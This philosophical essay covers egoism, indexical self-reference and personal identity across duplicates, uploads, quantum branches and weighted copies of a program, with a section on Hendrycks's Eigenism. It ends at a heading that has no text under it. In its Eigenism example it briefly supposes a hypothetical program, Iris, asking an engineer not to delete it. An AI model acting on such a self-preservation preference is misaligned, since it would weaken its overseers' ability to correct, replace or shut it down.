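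By definition, nobody else can have Ann's thisness, however many duplicates of her there are, so thisness seems to let an egoist distinguish Ann's good from that of her duplicates. But "the good of the individual who has Ann's thisness" just means "Ann's good", which other people can value too. If Bob adopts this value, he will look after Ann, while Ann, if she holds it, will look after herself only as long as she remembers that she is Ann.

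Believing in thisness doesn't make anyone an egoist either. Adams (1989) agreed with Parfit that rational egoism, which Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory, is wrong.

### What the two gods lack

Lewis's two gods have the opposite problem to Black's spheres. Many descriptions fit only one of the gods, such as "the god on the tallest mountain" and "the god who throws thunderbolts", and each god knows them all. Lewis suggested that they might see every part of their world equally well, so that neither could work out where he was looking from. A list of coordinates for every mountain would not help, because neither god would know which entry was his own.

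The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the term "self-location" can be misleading. When the shopper in Perry's story realised that he was making a mess, he located himself among the world's messy shoppers, but he already knew which supermarket he was in. So what "I" adds to a description need not be a position in space.

Such cases don't require anyone to be ignorant. In another of Perry's examples, which the encyclopedia retells with Perry and Lewis as the hikers, a bear attacks John while David looks on. They agree about who is where and whom the bear is attacking, but John curls up in a ball and David runs for help, because only John believes "The bear is attacking me."

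Suppose an avalanche is about to hit the coldest mountain, and both gods are egoists. Each knows what the god on that mountain should do to save himself, but he doesn't know whether to do it because he doesn't know whether he is that god. No value in the description form could guide him until he found out, even one that mentioned the right mountain.

But generous gods would have the same problem. If both wanted only to feed the hungry, the one who could throw down manna would still need to know that he was that god. Anyone who acts needs some way to apply a plan to himself, whatever the plan is for. Lewis's example shows that a person can know every fact about the world and still be unable to act, but it doesn't show that he should aim at his own good when he does act. It also doesn't settle whether some facts hold only from one perspective, since Lewis explained the example by revising his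 account of the objects of belief, without adding any facts to the world.

### If "I" matters, why not "now"?

A person deciding what to do asks "What should I do now?" Parfit noticed that he doesn't usually need to add "here", because someone who is in one place can't also be in another. If a person could be in several places at once, he would have to add it. (A traveller who insisted that he was both men on Mars would be in this position, since the advice "ask for the hotel room" might be good in one booth and useless in the other.)

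"Now" can't be left out so easily, and Parfit used it to attack egoism. An egoist gives special weight to himself but not to the present, so Parfit called egoism "incompletely relative". An impartial moralist is neutral between people and between times. A present-aim theorist, who thinks that what I have most reason to do depends on what I want or value now, rejects both kinds of neutrality. The egoist is in the middle, and Parfit thought that both sides could use the egoist's own arguments against him.

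Parfit imagined a man called Proximus, who knows all the facts and thinks clearly but cares less about pains the further in the future they are. He will put off a visit to the dentist even if the delay makes it hurt more. An egoist will want to object that a pain next year will hurt just as much as one today. Parfit considered this the best objection to Proximus, but an egoist can't safely use it, because a pain in Bob's tooth also hurts just as much as one in Ann's. If Ann may discount a pain because it is Bob's, Proximus can ask why he may not discount one because it is further in the future.

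Several readers defended the egoist in reply to *Incompletely Relative Rationality* (2005), a blog post that restates the argument. One wrote, "I will be my future self, given time. I won't ever be you." The author answered that this only repeats that one difference is between times and the other between people, without explaining why a difference between people should matter more.

Another reader said that I control my own actions and not yours. This explains why I have to make my own decisions, but I can control next year's actions now only by influencing the person who will perform them, and I can influence other people too. A third reader objected that if the present shrank to no time at all, nobody could try to move a hand and then move it. That is a good objection to the view that we should care only about this instant, which Parfit himself called absurd. It doesn't apply to the present-aim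 theorist, who can care about next year as long as he cares about it now.

The egoist has a stronger argument from compensation. If Ann has a tooth drilled today, she herself enjoys the benefit later, but if she suffers for Bob's sake, nobody compensates her. This gives the egoist a reason to treat times differently from people, provided that being the same person over time is as important as Sidgwick thought. Parfit denied that it was, so the argument won't persuade anyone who agrees with him. It is also less clear for someone about to divide into B and C, since a sacrifice today may benefit only B.

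Or the egoist may say that we can see without argument that it is irrational to care about timing. Parfit answered with another imaginary case. I wake up in hospital, not knowing whether I have already had a painful operation. The surgeons have to perform it without anaesthetic, and they make patients forget it afterwards. The nurse can't remember which patient I am. Either I suffered for ten hours yesterday, or I will suffer for one hour later today.

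Someone completely neutral about time would hope for the one hour, because his life would then contain nine fewer hours of agony. Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already had the ten, and most people would probably feel the same. The formula *V*(*w*, *t*, *i*) used earlier gives the same ranking as they do, because it counts only the good that comes to *i* from *t* onwards. Using it already means treating the past differently because of where "now" falls, though this looks harmless since nobody can change the past.

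Parfit's argument doesn't show that the egoist ought to be impartial. The blog's author concluded that we aren't forced into altruism, and that a person who ignored his own future might not be irrational either. But the egoist can no longer call Proximus irrational without explaining why time is different. If he accepts that "now" matters too, his values will contain two indexicals instead of one, which doesn't help him answer McFadzean.

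### Duplicates too far away to see

Some cosmological theories imply that each of us already has exact duplicates. This follows from four assumptions: space is infinite, or at least extremely large; matter fills it in roughly the same way everywhere; a region of a given size can contain only finitely many distinguishable arrangements of matter; and the early universe distributed these arrangements at random, with some chance of each. If all four are true, every arrangement that occurs once also occurs elsewhere, including the arrangements that make up each of us.

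In a 2003 article for *Scientific American*, the cosmologist Max Tegmark estimated that the nearest such duplicate is about 10^(10^28) metres away, a 1 followed by ten billion billion billion zeros. The observable universe is only about 10^27 metres across, a 1 followed by 27 zeros.

Such a number comes from the count of possible arrangements. If there are *N* equally likely ones, we would have to search about *N* regions to find a particular one again. The number of regions within reach grows with the cube of the distance, so the nearest match should be about *N*^(1/3) regions away. *N* is so large that even its cube root is enormous, and measuring the distance in light-years instead of metres hardly matters because it removes only sixteen zeros. The assumptions matter much more. No telescope can show that space is infinite, and if it is finite and not vastly larger than the part we can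 see, there is probably no duplicate at all.

Unlike Black's spheres, the traveller and his distant double could be distinguished by a detailed enough description of their surroundings, even though their bodies and rooms may be identical. Adams imagined a universe without such differences, which repeats in every direction like wallpaper, but random variation gives us no reason to expect such a universe.

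An egoist has a practical reason to ignore his distant double, because no signal could reach the double soon enough to be worth planning for. He has the same reason not to worry about the soldiers at Waterloo, and he would have it even if he loved the double. He might also say that the double is not his successor, since nothing in his life caused the double's. But that reason comes from causal continuity, and it would hold equally if the double lived next door.

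Distance gives an egoist no independent reason to favour himself over his double. The traveller and his double are equally far from each other, so if each discounts the other for being far away, each has to use "me" to specify where the distance is measured from. An egoist who thought that distant pains mattered less would also have to mind a toothache less if he expected to have it on holiday in Australia.

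## Weighting copies by the computation they receive

A copy of a person that runs on a computer for a hundred years has more life in it than a copy that runs for an afternoon. An egoist with several such copies might therefore stop asking which of them is him and ask how much each one counts. He could give every running copy, or instance, a weight that grows with its speed, its running time or the amount of hardware it uses, and value an outcome at

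V = Σ *w*(*i*)·*u*(*i*),

where *u*(*i*) is the welfare of instance *i*, *w*(*i*) is its weight, and the sum runs over the instances that matter to him.

This formula can easily count running time twice. If one instance enjoys itself for ten hours and another for one hour, the first already has ten times the enjoyment. Also weighting each instance by its running time would count the first as having a hundred times as much. So *u* has to measure how well an instance is doing per hour, and the weight has to account for the number of hours.

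A fast computer complicates this, because it can run ten hours of a program's experience in one hour of clock time. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts or on how long it seems to last. If the seeming length is what matters, an instance on a fast computer has a longer life, which an egoist has ordinary reasons to want. Weighting copies by their hardware is harder to justify, since a bigger computer doesn't obviously give a program a better life.

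### Three instances of unequal weight

Suppose an engineer is about to copy a program called Iris onto a laptop, a desktop and a server, and then delete the original. The copies will have weights of 1, 2 and 10. Iris can choose between two plans. Under plan P, the laptop and desktop copies each get a welfare of 8 and the server copy gets nothing. Under plan Q, the server copy gets 4 and the other two get nothing.

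Iris could use the weights to value every instance of the program, to value only the instances that continue from Iris, or to decide which single instance is Iris.

| How the weights work | Whose values | Plan P | Plan Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight every instance | Iris or any copy | 24 | 40 | Q |
| Weight one's own continuers | Iris, before the copying | 24 | 40 | Q |
| Weight one's own continuers | The laptop copy, afterwards | 8 | 0 | P |
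| Count only the heaviest instance | Iris or any copy | 0 | 4 | Q |

McFadzean objects that computational weighting "abandons uniqueness". He has in mind the rule that weights every instance, which he says replaces "me" with a scheme for allocating value and so "concedes anti-egoism". He is right about this rule. The laptop copy gets nothing under plan Q, but if it holds this value, it should still want plan Q. It should want plan Q even if the program on the server had no connection to Iris and only happened to match the laptop copy.

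His objection doesn't apply to the rule that weights only one's own continuers. Under this rule Iris has no unique successor, but it still favours its own successors over everybody else's, just as the patient cared about both people who had half his brain. This bias comes from limiting the rule to Iris's own successors, since the weights only divide its concern among them. After the copying, each copy has only itself to continue, and its weight makes no difference to what it should do, because multiplying 8 and 0 by the same positive number leaves 8 larger. The laptop copy therefore regrets that Iris chose plan Q.

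Counting only the heaviest instance keeps "me" unique, but the rule has other problems. If the owner of the desktop fits a new processor that raises its weight from 2 to 10, it ties with the server and the rule doesn't pick either. If she raises it to 11, "me" moves from the server to the desktop, although nothing has happened on the server. The laptop copy can become "me" by buying enough hardware. The rule also makes sabotage count as an improvement. Suppose the laptop and desktop copies are each doing well, at 8, and the server copy less well, at 4. The outcome is worth 4, because only the server copy counts. If somebody slows the server until it is lighter than the desktop, the outcome is worth 8, though nobody is better off. An egoist who bribed a nurse to destroy half of his own brain would make the same mistake.

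### Whether more hardware makes more experience

Iris would have a reason to favour the server copy if there were more experience on the server. In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) asked whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two streams of experience or share one. He argued that there are two, a view he called Duplication, and called the alternative Unification. Duplication might support the claim that there is more experience on the server.

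One of Bostrom's arguments is ethical. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world, so the copy's pain is no reason against making it. He found this hard to believe. The problem is worse if the universe is infinite and chance produces every possible state of a human brain somewhere, because every possible pain would then already exist and nobody could cause any more by hurting people.

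Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine scientific evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will get a reading of 3.1 by fluke, but far more will get the correct one. Bostrom thinks this difference in numbers is why our reading is good evidence. If Unification were true, each distinct experience would occur only once, so correct readings would no longer be more common.

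If the server runs ten separate copies of Iris, these arguments support giving it a weight of 10. But then the weight is only a count of instances, each with a weight of 1. It is less clear that one instance has more experience because it uses more material, and Bostrom's own example suggests that it doesn't.

He imagined a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program. A flat surface runs down the middle of each wire, and no current happens to cross it. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation in along this surface, then pulls the two halves of the computer apart. There is one stream of experience at the start and, if Duplication is true, two at the end.

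The insulation must have added the extra copy. Merely imagining a surface between the halves can't have done so, and neither can moving them apart, because they were already working independently. Before the insulation was inserted, current could have bypassed a blockage in the upper half of a wire by flowing through the lower half. Afterwards, the halves could have responded differently to different inputs.

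In this model, signal strength isn't part of the computation, so a computer with wires twice as thick and twice the current has only one stream of experience until somebody divides the computer. Duplicating each small component doesn't add a second stream either if the signals from each pair merge before reaching the next, because the machine still performs only one computation complex enough for a mind. Bostrom thought that a second stream begins to appear once the separate stretches of circuit are large enough and stay separate for long enough. He also argued that unreliable components or partly parallel circuits can produce a fractional number of identical experiences. A weight of 1.5 could therefore be meaningful, but it couldn't be found by measuring the computer's mass.

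Someone could accept Duplication and still doubt that two identical streams are worth twice as much as one. A participant in the online discussion *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* drew this distinction and asked which of the two views explained people's preferences about copies. Bostrom's argument from the copied pain seems strong because most of us would object to making the copy, but it doesn't show that we should object exactly twice as much to two identical pains as to one. Kent raises the related question of whether two agents could have the same experiences while one had a "thicker" consciousness that deserved more weight, and observes that people disagree even about whether the question makes sense.

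An egoist has a more basic problem with the argument. Bostrom says he isn't discussing personal identity, and that one person might have two identical experiences at once or two people might share a single experience. There can be more experience in the world without the egoist having any more of it. If somebody duplicates Bob's toothache, there is more pain, but Ann, as an egoist, has no more reason to care.

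### Weight by length of program

Another argument, from a proposal called UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), assigns weight to hardware more directly. Finney (2005) set out the proposal in *UD + ASSA*, on a mailing list about the idea that everything possible exists.

The universal distribution assigns a weight, or measure, to every pattern of information. A pattern's measure is the probability that a universal computer, one that can run any program, will output it when given a program written by coin tosses. Each extra bit halves the probability of a particular program, so short programs contribute the most. If the shortest program that outputs a pattern is *K* bits long, the pattern's measure is roughly 2^(−*K*). Under the self-selection assumption, you should then regard your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, with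 those of higher measure more likely to be drawn.

Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* suggests that observers like us get most of their measure from programs with two parts. One part produces a universe in which observers evolve, and the other finds a particular observer in it. Each part can be fairly short, so the two together take fewer bits than the very long program needed to write out the observer's whole mind bit by bit.

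A simple model shows how this could favour large computers. Suppose the universe consists of 1,024 cells of equal size, and the program finds an observer by giving the address of any cell that the observer's computer occupies. An address takes ten bits, so a random one points to a given cell with probability 1/1,024. If the laptop fills one cell, the desktop two and the server ten, a random address finds them with probabilities of 1/1,024, 2/1,024 and 10/1,024, in proportion to the earlier weights of 1, 2 and 10. Finney pointed out that exact copies also add to a pattern's measure, because they give random programs more ways to find it.

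Making a wire thicker adds no experience on Bostrom's account, but on this model it gives the copy more weight because it makes the computer easier to find. Being easy to find is an odd reason for a copy to matter more. If there are a million booths on Mars, most booth numbers take about twenty bits to write, but a much shorter program can specify booth 1 or booth 1,000,000. An egoist who cared about measure would have a reason to ask for a booth with a round number, even if all the booths were equally comfortable.

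The weights also depend on which universal computer one starts with, and Finney admits in the summary that this choice is arbitrary. Changing computers changes a program's length by at most a fixed amount, which is why mathematicians call the distribution universal, but that amount may be large. If the new computer needs ten more bits to locate the server copy and no more to locate the laptop copy, the server copy's weight relative to the laptop copy falls by a factor of 1,024, from ten times as heavy to about a hundredth as heavy, even though neither machine has changed. McFadzean's complaint about arbitrary coordinates is therefore fair here, although it was unfair to a person who cares about distances.

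UDASSA also addresses a different question from the egoist's, since its weights are for working out who I am likely to be. Once the laptop copy sees that it is on a laptop, it has no use for the probability that it is on the server, and nothing in the proposal gives it a reason to care about the server copy. Finney called his statement of the link between measure and experience "relatively vague". He noted that it leaves unclear how an observer moves from one moment to the next, and that it seems to allow for the possibility of being a table or the number 3. Wei Dai, who came up with UDASSA, later moved away from it, as he says in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*.

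### Branches that count for more

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics provides a better precedent for giving successors unequal weights. On this interpretation, a physicist who measures whether a particle is spinning "up" or "down" has a successor in each of two branches, one for each result. Quantum theory assigns each branch a number called an amplitude. Physicists normally treat the square of its size as the probability of that result, which is called the Born rule. But if both results are certain to happen, it is hard to say what a probability of 0.9 for one of them could mean.

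In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003), Hilary Greaves argues that a rational believer in many worlds should care about her successors in proportion to the squared amplitudes, or weights, of their branches. Greaves denies that the physicist is uncertain about anything. The physicist knows that one successor will see "up" and another "down", and there is no further fact about which of them she will become.

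In Greaves's example, someone who hates olives has to decide whether to sign a form. If she signs, her spin-up successor must eat olives and her spin-down successor gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Suppose nothing is worth 0 to her, olives −1 and chocolate 1. If the spin-down branch has weight *p*, signing is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so she should sign whenever *p* is more than a half. If *p* is 0.9, signing is worth 0.8. If she cared about both successors equally, signing would be worth 0 and she would have no reason to prefer either choice.

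Greaves argued that nobody can care equally about every branch, even though doing so seems fairer because every branch is equally real. Her reason was that there is no definite number of branches. The physical process that separates them does so only approximately, and slightly different ways of drawing the boundaries can give very different numbers of branches with chocolate in them, though the total weight of those branches stays almost the same. The choice of how finely to divide them is also arbitrary, and many of the interactions that cause branching do so continuously.

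That rules out equal weights without proving that the Born weights are right. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace had tried to prove that they are from principles of rational choice. Greaves identified a weak point in their proof, the assumption that a rational person doesn't care how someone carries out a measurement as long as it measures the same thing. On the simple picture in which we can count branches, one method might produce two successors and another a hundred, and a person could reasonably care about the difference. She concluded that believers in many worlds may have to accept the Born weights as a basic principle.

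She thought this was no worse than the position of anyone who accepts Parfit's view of personal identity. If asked why he cares about later people who are continuous with him, such a person can say only that this is what self-interest is. He might add Parfit's evolutionary explanation. A similar explanation applies to the weights of branches, since creatures that ignored them would have few descendants in the heavy branches.

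Greaves allows us to say that there is "more of" a successor in a heavy branch, but not that this successor is more real. Someone who weights copies by hardware might say the same about the copy on the server, but with much less support. Greaves's proposal is meant to let believers in many worlds keep treating the results of quantum experiments as evidence, whereas no science depends on weighting programs by the size of their computers. We can also usually count computers, so equal weights remain an option. And buying a second server adds hardware, while drawing the boundaries between branches more finely doesn't increase their total weight.

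Her proposal also resembles the rule for one's own continuers. The physicist weights the branches that contain her successors, but the weights don't explain why she started with her own successors rather than her assistant's.

### Copies weighted by body mass

If the weights are a basic principle, somebody could choose different ones. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert. While I sleep, scientists make five copies of me and destroy my original body. They assign the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 to the copies at random and keep them in comas for a year, feeding each in proportion to her number. When the copies wake up, they differ greatly in mass. Before she can find out how heavy she is, each copy has to bet on which number she has. They have the same evidence and think alike, so they will all make the same bet.

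If the copies want as many of them as possible to win, they should bet on 1, because two of them have that number. But suppose they care about each copy in proportion to her mass, and mass is proportional to the numbers. The copy with number 10 then has 10/18 of the total mass, while the two with number 1 have only 2/18 between them. The copies should then bet on 10, even though four of the five will lose.

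Emily Adlam used the example to argue that when people know everything about the world except which of several identical observers they are, no particular set of probabilities is rationally compulsory. The probabilities they bet with just express how much they care about each observer's winnings. Any weights will do as long as none is negative. (With negative weights, someone could offer the copies a set of bets that they would accept and that would be certain to lose all of them money.)

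Some weightings are more sensible than others. In some physical theories, random fluctuations produce vast numbers of brains that have exactly my present experiences and then fall apart. Adlam thinks it would be reasonable not to care how much these brains win, since they won't last long enough to spend it. Weighting copies by body mass is less sensible, but it isn't inconsistent.

Greaves thinks that a rational person should use the branch weights but, like Adlam, she accepts that someone who ignores them is consistent. They disagree mainly about whether reason can require more than consistency. On either view, a weighting's coherence isn't a reason to adopt it. Iris could consistently give its three copies weights of 1, 2 and 10, weight them equally, or weight them by the age of their keyboards. If it weights them by computation, that choice expresses what it cares about and doesn't help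 it find out which copy it is.

This doesn't help McFadzean either. If any weights are permissible, then giving one copy a weight of 1 and the others 0 must be permissible too. But the egoist wants to explain why a particular copy gets the 1, and assigning it that weight doesn't explain why.

### Eigenism

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has proposed a weighting that tries to explain where the weights come from. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, argues that an agent should value an outcome at

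*S*ᵤ = Σ *c*ᵤ(*i*)·*w*(*i*).

In this formula, *w*(*i*) is the wellbeing of *i*, and *c*ᵤ(*i*) is the weight given to that wellbeing. The weight is the "connectedness" of *i* to the agent's pattern *u*, which includes whatever makes the agent distinctive, such as its memories, values, relationships and skills. The sum covers every human, animal or machine that has wellbeing. Hendrycks developed the theory for AI systems, which people can copy, merge and update, and then extended it to humans. He hopes that an AI which shares a long private history with particular people will come to count their good as partly its own.

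If *c* is 1 for everyone, the formula gives utilitarianism. Hendrycks says that if *c* is 1 for the currently running instance and 0 for everything else, the formula gives egoism, and an AI with these weights would regard a move to a faster computer as death. (An egoist who thinks he survives teletransportation would disagree, but he means something different by "me".) Hendrycks recommends values between these extremes.

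He proposes to measure connectedness by shared information. Counting everything two programs have in common would give silly results, because millions of programs know English. So he divides the credit for each piece of information among those who carry it, using a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the credit for a joint achievement. If the pieces are independent of one another, the formula is

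*c*ᵤ(*i*) = (1/*H*(*u*)) Σ *H*(*X*)/*n*(*X*),

where the sum covers each piece *X* of the pattern that *i* carries. *H*(*X*) is the amount of information in the piece, *n*(*X*) is the number of carriers, and *H*(*u*) is the amount of information in the whole pattern.

Suppose Iris's pattern consists of 100 independent bits. Iris and three other programs all carry 80 of them, and only Iris carries the remaining 20. Each of the four programs gets a quarter of the credit for the 80 shared bits, which is 20 bits, and Iris also gets full credit for its 20 unshared bits. Iris's connectedness to this pattern is therefore (20 + 20)/100 = 0.40, and each other program's is 20/100 = 0.20. The four figures add up to 1.

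If all four carried all 100 bits, each would have a connectedness of 0.25. The formula therefore averages the welfare of exact copies instead of adding it up. Four identical copies with a wellbeing of 8 are worth 8 in total, the same as one. Hendrycks compares deleting 999 of a thousand identical copies with shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, where little is lost as long as one remains. Once the copies have had different experiences, each carries something unique, and deleting one becomes more serious.

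He also estimates connectedness for a typical person, but warns that the figures are only illustrative. The person gets 0.577, a spouse 0.093, an only child 0.085 and a best friend 0.020. A stranger in another country gets less than a trillionth.

### Whose pattern it is

Egoism still contains indexicals when it is stated in terms of "the currently running instance". On a server running a thousand instances of Iris, that phrase describes all of them. To pick out one, it has to mean "*this* instance", and "currently" means "now".

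The mathematics shows the same thing. Hendrycks writes the egoist's weights as the Kronecker delta, δᵢⱼ, which is 1 if *i* and *j* are the same and 0 if they are different. The first subscript stands for the agent doing the valuing, and the second for the individual whose good is in question. Exchanging the names of two instances in both places doesn't change δ, so it passes McFadzean's test for the same reason that welfare on centred worlds did. Egoism in this form is coherent, but the first subscript is the "me" that the egoist wanted to explain.

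Hendrycks's own version of the weights replaces that subscript with the pattern *u*, a list of 100 bits that anyone can write out without using the word "I". But a value that mentions only a list of bits is in the description form, so a complete stranger could adopt it and devote himself to Iris's pattern.

Iris will also learn things. If its value always refers to the original 100 bits, the friendships it forms next year won't add to the pattern it is trying to preserve. If the value refers to the pattern Iris has when it chooses, it again means "*my* pattern *now*", and two copies of Iris that started with the same value would come to want different things as their memories diverged.

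Sharing the credit also has the awkward result that a chance duplicate of the traveller on a distant planet halves the traveller's connectedness to himself, although neither has ever affected the other. The formula implies this because the duplicate carries every piece of the traveller's pattern. Hendrycks points out that the total credit for a pattern is finite, so an infinite population can't have infinite value. But if space contains infinitely many exact duplicates of the traveller, dividing a finite amount of credit equally among them all leaves each one, including the traveller, with none.

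Hendrycks calls the agent's concern "rational self-interest" but says it is broader than egoism. For example, his figures for a typical person give a weight of 0.577 to oneself and 0.093 to one's spouse, so a benefit of 7 to the spouse counts for about 0.65, more than a benefit of 1 to oneself. The person should therefore give up the smaller benefit for the spouse's sake, even with nothing in return.

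Iris might even have to accept its own deletion. Suppose Iris has a wellbeing of 1, low but enough to make its life worth living, and each of the other three programs has a wellbeing of 10. Weighted by connectedness, their total wellbeing is 0.40 × 1 + 3 × 0.20 × 10 = 6.4. If the engineer deletes Iris, the 20 bits that only Iris carried disappear, but the other three now share the credit for the remaining 80 bits. Their connectedness then adds up to 0.80, so the total rises to 8. An eigenist Iris should therefore agree to the deletion, whereas an egoist Iris would ask the engineer to leave it running.

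## Substrate and the claim that minds cannot be copied

The engineer could copy Iris because Iris is a program, and any suitable computer will run it. A human egoist may answer that he isn't a program. He is made of living tissue, and he could insist that nobody made of anything else can be him.

An egoist who appeals to his substrate may mean a kind of material, such as living neurons, or one particular piece of it, the brain now inside his skull. McFadzean objects to each. If several instances have the substrate, the egoist must still choose between equals. If only one has it, his values are "brittle", because a better model of the world might reveal instances he didn't know about.

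### Living neurons as a kind

About eight billion people have brains made of living neurons, so someone who valued all of them would not be an egoist. To remain one, he has to combine the material with some other criterion. He might care about later people who are causally continuous with him and also have living brains.

This rule excludes an upload, a computer simulation based on a scan of the traveller's brain. It doesn't help him choose between the two booths on Mars, because the machine there builds both men out of fresh organic matter.

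The rule may be unnecessary even for uploads. If an upload isn't conscious, nothing can go well or badly for it, so an egoist has no reason to spend money on its comfort, with or without the rule. If it is conscious, he has to explain why the material in its processor means he shouldn't care about a successor who remembers his childhood and dreads pain as he does. Critics who asked why eye colour should matter could also ask why it should matter whether a successor is made of carbon.

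Researchers still disagree about whether a digital copy of a brain would be conscious. Functionalists expect that an accurate one would be, because they think a mind depends on how its states cause one another and not on what it is made of. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present course but becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. Kent leaves the question open, because we can imagine theories on which consciousness depends on the physical substrate as well as the functional organisation. Asking the copy wouldn't settle it, because an accurate copy would claim to be conscious either way. So an egoist considering an upload can't be sure that the copy would be conscious.

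### The organism and the brain

An egoist who uses "me" to mean one particular piece of living matter has better support. Eric Olson defends animalism, the view that each of us is a human animal. A human animal is sitting in your chair, and it has a healthy brain, so it can presumably think. If you were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair, so Olson concludes that you are the animal. In *An Argument for Animalism* (2003), he calls the view "deeply unpopular", and its supporters still appear to be a minority, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

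Jeff McMahan disagrees with Olson. In *The Metaphysics of Brain Death* (1995), he argues that the person and the organism are distinct and that each needs its own account of death. He considers the usual standard, whole-brain death, an unstable compromise between the view that a person ceases to exist when she permanently loses the capacity for consciousness and the view that an organism dies when it stops functioning as an integrated whole. In later work, he describes a person as an embodied mind, the conscious part of an organism. On this view, she continues to exist as long as enough of her brain survives and can still support consciousness, even if she loses her memories and character.

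Peter Unger reaches a similar position from a psychological starting point. He thinks a person survives only if their basic mental capacities, such as the capacity for experience and simple reasoning, continue and something physical carries them without a break. A radio signal to Mars doesn't do this, so on Unger's view the traveller shouldn't press the button. Parfit later defended the idea that we are something like the thinking parts of animals.

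These views differ on what a selfish person should do. In an encyclopedia entry on personal identity, Olson imagines that surgeons will put one person's brain into another's head, and neither person has a choice. Call the donor Ann and the recipient Bob. The person who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless Ann or Bob pays a large sum in advance. On the views of McMahan and Unger, Ann should pay, because she will wake up in Bob's body. If Bob is an organism that merely acquires a new brain, he should pay, because he will be the one in pain, even though he will remember Ann's childhood and believe that he is Ann.

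It is hard to believe that Ann has no selfish reason to pay. Olson doesn't need to deny that she has one, because he treats who will wake up and whom she has reason to care about as largely independent questions. But an egoist who uses animalism to define whose good he pursues can't separate the two questions.

The table shows what each view implies when doctors alter a patient's brain. Thought and memory depend mostly on the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain.

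| What happens | Where the patient is if he is an organism | Where he is if he goes with enough of the same functioning brain |
|---|---|---|
| Food and breath gradually replace the atoms in his brain | In the same body | In the same body |
| Surgeons move his cerebrum into another body | In the body left behind | In the new body |
| Surgeons put the two halves of his cerebrum into two bodies | In the body left behind | In neither, or tied between two |
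| Surgeons gradually replace his neurons with living ones | In the same body | In the same body |
| Surgeons gradually replace his neurons with electronic ones | In the same body, with a large implant | In the same body, if the electronic parts become parts of his brain |

When the surgeons divide the cerebrum, animalism identifies the patient with exactly one individual, which causal continuity couldn't do. But that individual is a breathing body that will never feel anything again. Under animalism, the two people who remember the patient's life are not him, so as an egoist he has no reason to care whether they wake up in a hotel or in prison.

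Suppose a man has to decide whether to save for decades of hospital care in case he permanently loses consciousness but his body goes on living. If he is an organism, he will still be there, and if McMahan is right, he will be gone. Either way, an egoist has the same reason to spend the money on something else, because there will be no more experiences that could be good for him. He seems to care about the capacity for experience, and about the organism only while it supports that capacity.

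The brain view fits this concern better, but the word "enough" causes trouble when the brain is divided. If half a cerebrum is enough, as it has been for some patients, both recipients qualify. The egoist could require more than half, so that two people could never both qualify. But then someone who loses slightly more than half of his brain ceases to exist, even if he still recognises his family. And if the surgeon gives one recipient 51 per cent and the other 49, the patient should care only about the one with 51, although both will wake up with equally good minds and a slightly different cut would have made him the other one.

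### Replacing a brain piece by piece

The particular piece of matter can't be a fixed set of atoms. Most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime, but atoms constantly enter and leave them, the water quickly and the proteins and fats more slowly. An egoist who valued only his present atoms would therefore have little reason to save for retirement. The structure lasts because it keeps its form while its matter changes.

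Parfit used an imagined operation to ask why the speed of this change should matter. All of a patient's brain cells have a defect that will eventually be fatal, and a surgeon can replace them with exact replicas that lack it. The surgeon could do this in a hundred operations, each time replacing a hundredth of the brain. Or he could remove all the parts before inserting any replicas. In the first procedure, each replica becomes part of a working brain, so the brain survives. In the second, the old brain ceases to exist and the surgeon builds a new one. The person who wakes up has the same cells in the same arrangement in both cases, and Parfit couldn't believe that the patient's survival depended on the order in which the surgeon worked.

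A defender of the brain view could say that it does, since only the gradual procedure keeps a mind going throughout. He then has to explain which earlier brain the present one must overlap with. After *k* operations, 1 − *k*/100 of the original brain remains, so after 51 less than half is left. But each operation leaves 99 per cent of the brain as it was just before. The patient therefore disappears halfway through if we compare his brain with the original, but survives all hundred operations if we compare it with the brain just before each one. The brain view has a good reason to use the step-by-step comparison, since ordinary metabolism replaces the brain's atoms and would otherwise be fatal.

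If each replacement is a chip that does the same job as the old tissue, the brain still changes gradually, as it did with the living replicas, but it ends up a different kind of thing, so the two meanings of substrate no longer coincide. Someone who thinks only living neurons can be conscious has to say that the patient's experience fades or stops at some point, while he keeps reporting that he can see the ceiling and feel his feet. The philosopher David Chalmers thought it very implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience, and took this as evidence that the chips would preserve it.

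Marvin Minsky agreed for a simpler reason. In *Individual Identities*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, he describes a mind as a way in which each state gives rise to the next, so replacing parts of a brain can't affect the mind unless it changes that sequence. If Minsky is right, an egoist has no reason to fear the chips, but he also loses his reason for preferring his own brain to a machine next door that goes through the same sequence. Minsky thinks it is only a matter of words whether that machine would be right to call itself the egoist.

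Dowland (2016) discusses an objection to the view that we are brains, which is that a brain's parts could be replaced with inorganic ones. Defenders of the view can answer it if they also accept a sparse ontology, on which fewer collections of parts make up an object. Such a theory may settle which objects exist before and after an operation, but an egoist would still have to ask whether his plans for next year should depend on it.

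### Which brain is "this" brain?

Someone who says "I care about what happens to this brain" is using "this" to point to a particular brain. He can easily replace "this brain" with a description, such as "the brain in the skull of the patient who was in bed four at noon on Tuesday". That description still picks out the same brain after the patient moves to another hospital.

But this is the description form again. The nurse could hold the same value, and the brain's owner could hold it without realising the brain was his.

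Like causal continuity, the brain view gives an egoist a way to trace a person through time, but no way to determine which person to start with. Aaronson (2013) puts the problem in terms of physics in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. Nothing in the laws of nature identifies one suitably organised chunk of matter as the one whose experiences are yours.

### Why no machine can copy an unknown quantum state

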